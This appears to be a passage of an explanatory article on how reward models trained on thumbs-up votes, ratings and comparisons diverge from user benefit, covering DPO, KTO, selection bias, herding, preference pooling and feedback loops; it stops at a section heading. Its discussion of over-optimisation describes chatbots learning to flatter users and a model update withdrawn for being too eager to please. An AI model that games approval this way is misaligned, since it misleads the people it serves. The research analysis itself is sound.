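# How Learning from User Votes Goes Wrong: Failure Modes of Reward Models Trained on Explicit Feedback

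## How a thumbs-up or a downvote becomes a reward

Online services let users rate films from one to five stars, upvote or downvote forum comments, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answers. A service can simply count these votes, but many companies also use past votes to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an output that nobody has rated yet. The score the model gives an output is called the reward, and the company adjusts the service until its outputs score well.

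The reward is a proxy for how much an output benefits the person who receives it, which is harder to measure. Researchers have found many ways in which the reward can fail to match that benefit. Few users vote, and those who do are not typical. Past votes influence what people see next, and so what they can vote on. A system optimised strongly against a reward model exploits the model's errors, and people approve of answers that flatter or mislead them. A system can also raise its ratings by manipulating the rater, and some raters vote to steer the system. Each of these failures enters at a particular step of the training, and this section describes those steps in full.

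### Votes, comparisons and behaviour

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a downvote, a star rating or a written correction. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a service infers a judgement, such as a click, time spent watching or a return visit the next day. An early chatbot study, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used both kinds. Users voted on the bot's replies, and the researchers also computed rewards from features of the conversation text, such as the sentiment of the user's messages and signs of laughter. The sentiment and laughter scores correlated with the votes, which is some evidence that the two kinds of feedback measure something in common.

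*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on heart-emoji reactions, and classes the hearts as "implicit" signals. By the definition above they are explicit feedback, because a user who holds a finger on a message and picks a heart from a menu has made a deliberate judgement.

Explicit feedback can be a vote on one answer or a comparison, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. AI companies have mostly bought comparisons from annotators. Users usually see one answer at a time and so give single votes, although ChatGPT's interface has collected both votes and comparisons. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) describe the interface as of May 2023. It had thumbs under each answer, a text box that opened after a vote, and, when a user regenerated an answer, a question asking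 whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that such features encourage quick, frequent, individual verdicts on performance and discourage discussion among users. The choice of buttons therefore limits what a company can learn from the feedback.

### From votes to a score

The process is a cycle in which a company collects votes, fits a reward model to them, optimises the policy against the reward model, deploys the result, and collects votes on the new answers. The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy responds to prompt x with answer y.

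For single votes the natural reward model is a vote classifier, which estimates the probability of a thumbs-up:

P(up | x, y) = σ(s(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s is a score that can be any real number, and the function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The score usually comes from a language model whose output layer the engineers have replaced with one that produces a single number. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all votes, where v is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down:

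loss = −[ v · log P(up | x, y) + (1 − v) · log(1 − P(up | x, y)) ]

A confident mistake produces a large loss. If the classifier puts the chance of a thumbs-up at 99% and the user votes down, the loss is about 4.6, against 0.01 if the user votes up. Over many votes on similar answers, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true share of thumbs-up. Solving the formula for s gives s = log(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of approval. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this log-odds score as the reward.

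Meta's reward model for hearts is a classifier of this type. Han and colleagues trained it on one million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and the label. Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, so the researchers raised the share of hearts in the training set to 10%. This oversampling multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, which adds roughly 4.7 to every log-odds score but doesn't change the differences between answers. The labels are a harder problem, because a zero means only that the user didn't give a heart. An answer that annoyed the user gets the same label as one the user liked but didn't react to.

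Comparisons call for another formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Training then lowers −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the collected pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Adding ten to every reward wouldn't change the choices the model predicts. A vote on a single answer indicates whether that answer is any good, which a comparison doesn't show even for the better of two answers.

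In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that a plain classifier that gets the order right can replace the Bradley-Terry model for such purposes, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. Most chatbot training also uses the size of the gaps between scores.

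### From a score to a new policy

A company that has a reward model could simply train the policy to earn as much reward as possible. In practice engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with, written π₀. The objective is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, averaged over the answers the trained policy actually gives, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly movement is penalised. A small β gives the optimiser "more freedom to chase reward", while a large one holds the policy near its starting point (Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023)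 gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. To see why, put the penalty and the reward under one logarithm. For each prompt the objective becomes β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. In words, training takes the starting probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

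Real training only approaches this optimum. Engineers use reinforcement learning algorithms that update the policy in small steps, or they sample several responses and select among them. Han and colleagues drew four candidates at a time, trained on the best one, and limited drift with a KL penalty. Commercial chatbots are seldom trained on a vote-based reward alone, and Han and colleagues combined theirs with other rewards, using weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and at most 0.3 for hearts.

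### A worked example

Suppose users ask how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the policy gives a chatty answer and a terse one equally often. The chatty answer is approved by 80% of the users who see it, and the terse one by 60%, so the odds of approval are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, the chatty answer gets log 4 = 1.39 and the terse one gets log 1.5 = 0.41, a difference of 0.98.

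These rewards fit the Bradley-Terry model. If each answer gets one independent vote and the votes split, the chatty answer gets the thumbs-up 73% of the time, which matches the model's probability, σ(0.98).

The two answers have equal probability before training, so after optimisation the chatty answer is exp(0.98 / β) times as likely as the other. This is the ratio of the odds, 2.67, raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, the ratio is squared to give 7.1 to 1, or a probability of about 88% for the chatty answer. With β = 0.1, it is raised to the tenth power to give about 18,000 to 1, or a probability above 99.9%.

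| β | Share of chatty answers | Average approval | Share if the reward is the approval rate itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 74.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 77.5% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 80% | 88% |

The model now almost always gives the chatty answer because of a modest edge in approval, even though most readers of the terse answer liked it. Average approval rises only from 70% to 80%. The votes also don't show whether the 20% who disliked the chatty answer would have liked the terse one.

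The last column uses the same votes and formula, but with 0.8 and 0.6 as the rewards instead of their log-odds. The effect is much milder, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward. Errors in the score go through the same exponential. With β = 0.1, a reward model that overrates an answer by 0.2 makes that answer about seven times as likely, relative to other answers, as it should be.

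Repeating the training has the same effect as using a smaller β. If a company trains with β = 0.5, deploys the resulting policy, then trains it again on the same reward with that policy as the new starting point, the probability of the chatty answer rises from 88% after the first round to 98% after the second. A penalty that seems strict in any one round can allow a large change over several, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the leading chatbots of 2026 as products of many rounds.

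### Training without a separate reward model

The exact solution also opened a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward, which one can read off from how far it has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, though, only the difference between two rewards counts, and both answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels. That leaves a loss which needs nothing but the two policies and the pairs:

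loss = −log σ( β · log(π(winner) / π₀(winner)) − β · log(π(loser) / π₀(loser)) )

This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons in one stage, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The wine-stain example confirms the algebra. At β = 0.5, the chatty answer's probability rose from 50% to 88% and the terse one's fell from 50% to 12%. The ratio of new to old probability is different for each answer, and β times the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios is 0.98, the original reward gap.

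Thumbs do not fit this scheme. A user who votes down one answer has not named a better one, and without a second answer to the same prompt Z(x) does not cancel. A company could throw away every vote that lacks a partner, but that would be nearly all of them. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for this situation, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which takes single answers with an up or down label. As in DPO there is no separate reward model, and the implied reward of an answer is r = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). In place of the missing second answer KTO uses a reference point z₀, the average implied reward of the policy's own outputs, which is the KL divergence again. The loss for one example is

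thumbs-up: λ₊ · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

thumbs-down: λ₋ · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

where λ₊ and λ₋ are weights. A thumbs-up pushes the answer's implied reward above the reference point and a thumbs-down pushes it below. If the policy raises the probability of approved answers in some crude way that changes everything else too, z₀ rises as well and the gain vanishes. Computing z₀ exactly would take too much sampling, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch, and sets the estimate to zero if it comes out negative.

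KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In their experiments with money, the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO borrows the reference point and the S-shaped curve, but by default it weights gains and losses equally. After adjusting for the numbers of up and down votes, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting gains slightly more than losses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that when the model is a small yes-or-no classifier, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression that gives less weight to examples about which the classifier is already confident and has separate weights for good and bad examples.

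Jung and colleagues trained the ordinary vote classifier with the policy's implied reward as its score. They proved that its cross-entropy loss is always higher than the DPO loss on the corresponding pairs, because (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)) exceeds 1 + e^(−(a+b)). Lowering the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, which one would have used with comparisons. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization, adds its own reference point, midway between the average implied rewards of upvoted and downvoted answers. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) still treats it and KTO as the two representative methods for thumbs data.

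The proof assumes that upvotes and downvotes come from the same mix of prompts, which is generally untrue in a deployed system. Jung and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes well and codes badly. It will get upvotes mostly on writing requests and downvotes mostly on coding requests, so a model trained on those votes may learn to distinguish the topics instead of good and bad answers. To correct for this, they estimate how likely each prompt is to come from the upvoted set rather than the downvoted set, and weight the downvotes accordingly.

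Single labels have done surprisingly well in experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they could discard 90% of the approved answers, leaving one for every ten disapproved ones, and still outperform DPO. KTO also came out ahead when they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. But most of these labels were converted from other kinds of feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues took existing comparisons and counted the winner as a thumbs-up and the loser as a thumbs-down. Jung and colleagues built their more realistic test sets by treating a helpfulness score of five as an upvote and anything lower as a downvote. The results therefore show that the method works with unpaired answers and imbalanced labels, but they are much weaker evidence that it works with votes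 from real users.

Because KTO's curve flattens at both ends, examples that are very unlikely under the current policy have almost no effect on training. This reduces the effect of accidental votes, but the model can also fail to learn rare cases that it needs. When users disagree about the same pair of answers, the default version of KTO moves towards the majority preference. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

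### Where a vote and a benefit part

None of these formulas includes the user's benefit. They reflect it only if people vote for what does them good, and that assumption can fail simply because of who votes. A vote classifier learns the opinions of the people who vote, and the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters share one set of preferences. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that people with little digital literacy or poor access may be underrepresented in the data. A company that optimises the average vote is in effect deciding whose approval counts, usually without meaning to.

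Users can also vote only on the answers that the deployed policy gave to their prompts. The reward model has to extrapolate when it scores an answer unlike these, and optimisation moves the policy towards new answers. The next round of votes then covers a different set of answers, which depends partly on the previous votes.

The meaning of a vote is also unclear. A thumbs-up can mean "correct", "kind" or "thank you, that will do", and users often give it before trying the advice. At Meta, the hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on the hearts also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Paid comparisons have a similar problem. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement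 Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) asks whether hours of repetitive labelling change the preferences that the labels are meant to record, and whether a choice between two texts captures a preference at all.

The exponential in the optimum acts on a gap in approval the same way whether the gap reflects better help, a friendlier tone or an error in the reward model, and when β is small, any of these can decide nearly every answer. Past some point, further optimisation lowers true quality while the reward still rises, which is known as over-optimisation. The risk also applies to deployed models. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data were among the reward signals behind the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to please.

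## Who votes and how votes are pooled, 2007 to 2023

Collaborative filtering predicts how a person would rate a film or song from many other people's ratings. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In typical data sets, users have filled in only 1% to 5% of the cells (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2011, *Recommender Systems*). Until 2007, nearly all researchers treated the filled cells as a fair sample of the whole table. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It means that the chance of a rating being missing doesn't depend on its own value or on the value of any other missing rating (Marlin and Zemel, 2009, *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*).

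The condition fails if people watch the films they expect to like and then rate what they watch. The recorded ratings are then too high, and so are the predictions. Testing on held-back ratings can't expose the error, because those ratings also cover only films people chose to watch. Marlin and colleagues illustrate this with a service whose users only give five stars. A model trained on those ratings predicts five stars for everything and makes no errors on the held-back ratings, even if every unrated item deserves one star. YouTube was close to this case, with about 90% of its ratings at the maximum.

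### The Yahoo radio study

High ratings alone don't prove that the sample is biased, since people might like most things. To test for bias, researchers needed ratings of items that the raters had not picked. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues collected such ratings for *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first presented in 2007) from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. LaunchCast played each listener a personal stream of music and adjusted it to their ratings on a five-point scale.

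Over three weeks in 2006, 35,786 users each rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each. The main analysis covers the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs in normal use, so it compares two sets of ratings by the same people. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs rated in normal use. In about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well, so the listeners had not become harsher judges for the study.

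The participants also answered a survey, in which 64.85% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The table compares their answers with the researchers' estimates of how often a song of each value had a rating in the database, matching the five opinions to one to five stars.

| Opinion of the song | Users who say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance of a rating in the database |
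|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| Like | 72.6% | 6.3% |
| Love | 93.9% | 22.5% |

The two columns differ on songs that people hate. Listeners say they rate these far more readily than neutral songs, which makes sense because a rating was their only way to change what the station played. Yet the database held ratings for a smaller share of one-star songs than of three-star songs. This is probably because the survey asked about songs people hear, and a station that responds to ratings rarely plays songs its listener hates. Whether a rating exists therefore depends on both whether someone encounters the item and whether they then choose to rate it. Together, these two effects made a five-star song about 16 times as likely as a one-star song to have a rating.

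Marlin and colleagues then built the estimated chances into a model that groups users by taste. On the random songs, an ordinary version of the model was off by 1.21 stars on average, and a version that allowed for selective rating was off by 0.71. Making the ordinary version more complex improved its fit to the training ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for the random songs. Although the songs were chosen at random, the participants were not, since they joined by clicking a link.

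### Weighting votes by their propensity

Pollsters who reach too few young people count each young respondent more heavily. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this idea to recommender systems. Each possible rating has a propensity, the probability P that the system observes it. Let δ be whatever one wants to average, such as the error of a predicted rating, and N the number of all user-item pairs, rated or not. The inverse-propensity estimate is

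estimate = (1/N) · Σ δ / P, summed over the observed ratings only

A rating with a propensity of 1 in 50 appears one time in 50 and counts 50 times when it does. Its expected contribution is P · δ/P = δ, the same as if no ratings were missing. The estimate is therefore right on average if every propensity is correct and above zero.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 good and 100 bad. Users upvote 2% of the good answers, downvote 30% of the bad ones, and otherwise don't vote. The company receives 18 upvotes and 30 downvotes, an approval rate of 18/48, or 37.5%. With weighting, each upvote counts as 1/0.02 = 50 answers and each downvote as 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33. This gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, which restores the true rate of 90%.

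A biased sample can also make a company choose the worse of two models. Schnabel and colleagues took a complete table of film ratings, revealed 5% of it in a realistic pattern that favoured high ratings, and scored two deliberately flawed predictors. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films. The second predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films, which is a much less serious mistake. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first and 0.026 for the second. Because one-star ratings were so seldom visible, the plain average over visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which favoured the worse predictor. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

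Large weights make the estimate unstable. In the chatbot example, chance alone would often move the number of upvotes from 18 to 14 or 22, and at 50 answers per upvote, the estimated approval rate would be 70% or an impossible 110%. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. With 30 downvotes, the same two upvote counts then give estimates of 87.5% and 91.7%. This self-normalised version has a small bias but is usually much steadier.

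### When nobody knows the propensities

The example worked because it supplied the voting rates of 2% and 30%. A real company sees only the 18 upvotes, the 30 downvotes and the 952 answers without a vote. If 500 answers were good, voting rates of 3.6% and 6% would produce the same data. Any number of good answers from 18 to 970 is possible, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 97%.

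One could try to predict who will vote from observable features, such as the topic or the user's age. Schnabel and colleagues also tested this approach, using logistic regression. It is sound if those features fully explain who votes. In the example, however, voting depends on whether the answer was good, which is unknown for unrated answers. If good and bad answers have the same observable features, the regression gives them all the same propensity of 4.8%, and weighting returns the original 37.5%.

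Asking for ratings at random breaks the deadlock. Suppose the company picks 100 of the answers by lot, gets a rating for every one, and finds that 90 are good. Bayes' rule then gives the propensities:

P(vote | good) = P(good | vote) · P(vote) / P(good) = 0.375 × 0.048 / 0.9 = 0.02

The same calculation for bad answers gives 0.625 × 0.048 / 0.1 = 0.3. The 100 requested ratings were enough on their own to estimate average approval, but not to train a reward model. They can also be used to correct the much larger number of voluntary votes, including later ones, as long as voting habits stay the same. If many users ignore the request for ratings, selection bias returns.

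On the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate propensities for more than 300,000 voluntary ones. The mean squared error on the remaining random ratings fell from 1.89 to 0.99. They also had 290 people shop for a coat in a mock online store and estimated propensities from features of the shoppers and the coats. In that experiment, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two data sets differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the argument that random ratings supply information that features lack.

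The propensities and the ratings can also be learned together from voluntary data. Marlin and colleagues tried this, guided by their estimates from the random songs. The results were better than when the problem was ignored but much worse than when the propensities were held fixed, apparently because the model explained almost every missing rating as a two. Later work has refined the weights; *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024), for instance, allows for several causes of selection at once. But *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) objects that true propensities are often impossible to know in practice and that these methods have high variance.

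### Who votes on chatbots

Votes are also scarce on chatbots. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) analysed how 372 people used Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, over nine weeks. They clicked a thumb button on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 98% of conversations had no vote. Meta's users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed chatbots, with users voting 10 to 30 times as often on some topics as on others.

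The bias may run in the opposite direction from the one at LaunchCast. The Cider Chat researchers also scored the mood of developers' messages, and found extreme frustration in about 0.2% of turns and extreme satisfaction in about 0.03%. But developers who complain in text may not press the thumbs-down. Marlin and colleagues had expected the bias to vary between services, depending on what users gain by rating. LaunchCast listeners who praised a song would hear it more often, whereas developers get little in return for a thumbs-up.

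*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* uses a simulation in which dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. The method sorts conversations into topics, estimates an approval rate for each, and averages these rates, weighted by each topic's share of all conversations (poststratification). This corrects for users voting more often about some topics, such as code, than others, such as recipes, but doesn't by itself correct for dissatisfied users voting more within each topic. If every topic had the voting rates of the 1,000-answer example, each would show the same misleading 37.5% approval, and so would the average. The ten-to-one ratio is also an assumption of the simulation. Measuring it in a real chatbot would require data like Yahoo's, with ratings requested on randomly chosen answers to compare with the ones users volunteered.

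### Votes that change later votes

Weighting assumes that each recorded vote is the judgement the person would have made without seeing other people's votes, which is doubtful on sites that display scores. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a social news site whose users vote comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen new comments an artificial first vote, then compared the later votes on these comments with those on untouched ones. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to UPI (2013). Because the first vote was random, it contained no information about a comment's quality.

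A planted upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them by voting the comment up. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to both changed opinions and higher turnout. A planted vote of either kind drew more voters, and voters on this site tended to vote up. The effect also depended on the topic and on whether the viewer counted the author as a friend or an enemy. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the consequence path dependence, meaning that a comment's final score depends on the order in which votes arrive.

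Visible votes can also change who sees an item. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment by the computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger. Every two minutes for five months, their program picked the newest Reddit post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. A Reddit post's score affects whether it appears in people's feeds, so an early upvote can bring in extra readers as well as sway their opinions.

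For a reward model trained on such scores, the effect of random early votes is mostly noise that averages out over many comments. Herding does more damage if the earliest voters share a taste, because it then amplifies their preferences. Propensity weights can't undo this, because herding changes the votes themselves. People who rate a private chatbot conversation usually see no earlier votes, so this problem mainly affects forums, reviews and other public ratings.

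Votes can also change the people who receive them. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. In theory, reward and punishment should teach authors to write better comments, or at least make bad authors write less. To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone. They then paired authors who had similar past records and whose comments had almost identical predicted scores, but where one comment was received well and the other badly. On CNN this gave 35,640 pairs.

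Over their next three comments, the downvoted authors wrote worse text than before, while the upvoted authors showed no consistent change. The downvoted authors also posted about 30% more frequently, compared with 20% more for upvoted authors and 15% less for those who got no feedback. In the following week, the downvoted authors gave more downvotes to others. Voters also became harsher towards them. When a downvoted CNN author posted again in the same thread, the share of upvotes averaged 48 percentage points below the share predicted from the text. A reward model trained on those votes would partly learn an author's reputation.

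The findings on posting frequency and voting rest on simpler measurements than the finding on quality. The text model explained only about a quarter of the variation in human quality ratings, and the effect on quality was small. Downvoters may have noticed faults that the model missed, in which case the matched authors were not alike. Matching can also produce regression to the mean. Before matching, the average predicted quality was 0.81 for badly received comments and 0.89 for well received ones. After matching, it was 0.83 for both groups. Some downvoted authors may therefore have been matched on an unusually good comment and then returned to their normal level. Matching on past upvotes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that communities might do better to ignore bad comments than to downvote them.

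### Pooling people who disagree

Even if everyone voted, honestly and independently, a company would still have to combine the votes of people who want different things. Suppose 100 people compare an answer with a neutral alternative worth zero to all of them. The answer is worth 1 to 60 people and −5 to the other 40. It wins the vote by 60 to 40, but its mean value is (60 × 1 − 40 × 5)/100 = −1.4. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives the harmful answer a reward log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the alternative's. If the policy initially gives both equally often, optimisation with β = 0.1 raises the harmful answer's share to 98%.

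Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, which slightly pleases the majority but seriously harms students who need it.

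They proved that the Bradley-Terry model combines such preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. The proof looks at the point where training settles. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, at that point each answer a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over all other answers c

where p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c. The left side is the number of rivals that the model expects a to beat, and the right side is the number it beats on average in the data. A higher reward means a larger left side, so the answers' rewards must come in the same order as their average wins. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often.

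The Borda count can rank an answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to B to C, and another 40 prefer B to C to A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, which gives it a total of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. B gets 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, so its total of 1.4 earns the highest reward. Without C, which everyone likes less than B, A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick an option that beats every other among the known defects of the Borda count. The survey also cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has a vast range of possible answers and changes while the company collects data. The ranking can therefore depend on which answers happen to serve as rivals.

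Better voting rules would not recover the missing values. If the 40 opponents in the first example lost 1 instead of 5, the answer's mean value would be +0.2, but every vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the mean values from comparisons alone, however many there are. Thumbs have the same limitation, since a thumbs-down counts once whether the answer annoyed the user or did serious harm. Numerical ratings could in principle do better if people used the scale in the same way, because fitting a model to them by least squares recovers the mean.

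Ignoring the intensity of preferences is sometimes reasonable. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's valuation of an answer with its rank among all the answers, which stops a small group with extreme preferences from outweighing everyone else. Its ordering also matches the ordering by mean value when hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every answer. The two orderings can differ when people disagree mainly about particular answers, as with the Pell Grant.

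Their remedy, distributional preference learning, at least detects such answers. In place of a single score, the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, described in one version by a mean μ and a standard deviation s. When raters prefer a to b, the loss is

loss = −log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single 60-to-40 result doesn't determine the spread, because a small gap with little disagreement fits as well as a large gap with a lot. Comparisons with many other answers narrow it down. The spread stands for disagreement, so it needn't shrink as data accumulate. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

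The researchers tested both versions on a public data set from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data didn't include which instruction each rater had followed. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the share of variation that the answers themselves explained was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the mixture, so the method detected the conflict without labels. The researchers then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The cautious variants in the table score an answer by the bottom 1% of its range instead of by its average.

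| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

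The improvement comes entirely from the caution, since without it both new models did worse than the standard one. The test covered only the reward models' choices, not chatbots trained with them. Caution also helps only when the people who need protection are the ones an answer would hurt. It would reject the answer that harms 40 people by 5 each. But suppose including information about the Pell Grant is worth 10 to a fifth of students and −1 to the rest, while leaving it out is worth 0. Including it has a mean value of 1.2 but scores −1 under the cautious rule, so the chatbot would still leave it out.

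## Feedback loops and filter bubbles, 2010 to 2026

Users introduce selection bias by choosing what to rate. The system adds another bias by selecting what they see, so its outputs shape its training data. This feedback loop can go wrong even when every user rates every item honestly.

### A mistake that no vote corrects

Suppose a video service offers two topics, A and B, and one user rates every video it shows. The user would approve of 60% of the videos on A and 80% of those on B, but the service must estimate these rates from the votes so far. It starts each topic with one imaginary upvote and one imaginary downvote, so both estimates begin at 1/2.

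The user happens to dislike the first video on B. B now has one upvote and two downvotes, and its estimate falls to 1/3. A service that always shows the topic with the higher estimate then switches to A, and returns to B only if A's estimate drops below 1/3. The chance that this ever happens is about 21%, mostly because A's first two videos might both get downvotes. Once A has ten real votes, six of them up, the chance is about 1 in 2,500.

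From then on, the user approves of 60 videos in every 100 instead of 80. The service's records show no error, because it predicts 60% approval for A and gets 60%. It has stopped showing the topic it underestimated, so it no longer collects the votes that could correct the estimate. If it had overestimated a topic instead, it would have shown more of that topic and collected the votes that disproved the estimate.

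The remedy is exploration, which means showing items with low or uncertain estimates to learn about them. If the service shows B another fifty times and the user approves of 40 of the videos, B's estimate rises to (1 + 40)/(3 + 50), or about 0.77, and B overtakes A. If B's true approval rate were instead 1/3, as estimated after the first downvote, the fifty showings would produce a one-time loss of about 13 approvals compared with showing A. Leaving the mistake uncorrected loses 20 approvals in every hundred videos for as long as the service keeps showing A.

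Exploration needn't come in a block. Thompson sampling draws a random plausible approval rate for each topic, based on its votes, and shows the topic with the highest draw. After B's single downvote, 16% of the draws for B would still exceed 0.6, so the service would keep trying B until the votes settled the question. Another method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives a bonus to rarely shown items. In the version tested by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, an item's score is

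average reaction + √(2 · log(1 + t · log² t) / T)

where t is the number of rounds so far and T is the number of times the item has appeared. If A had appeared 99 times in 100 rounds and B only once, A would score 0.6 + 0.39 = 0.99 and B would score 0 + 3.91, so B would come next.

### When showing an item changes the taste for it

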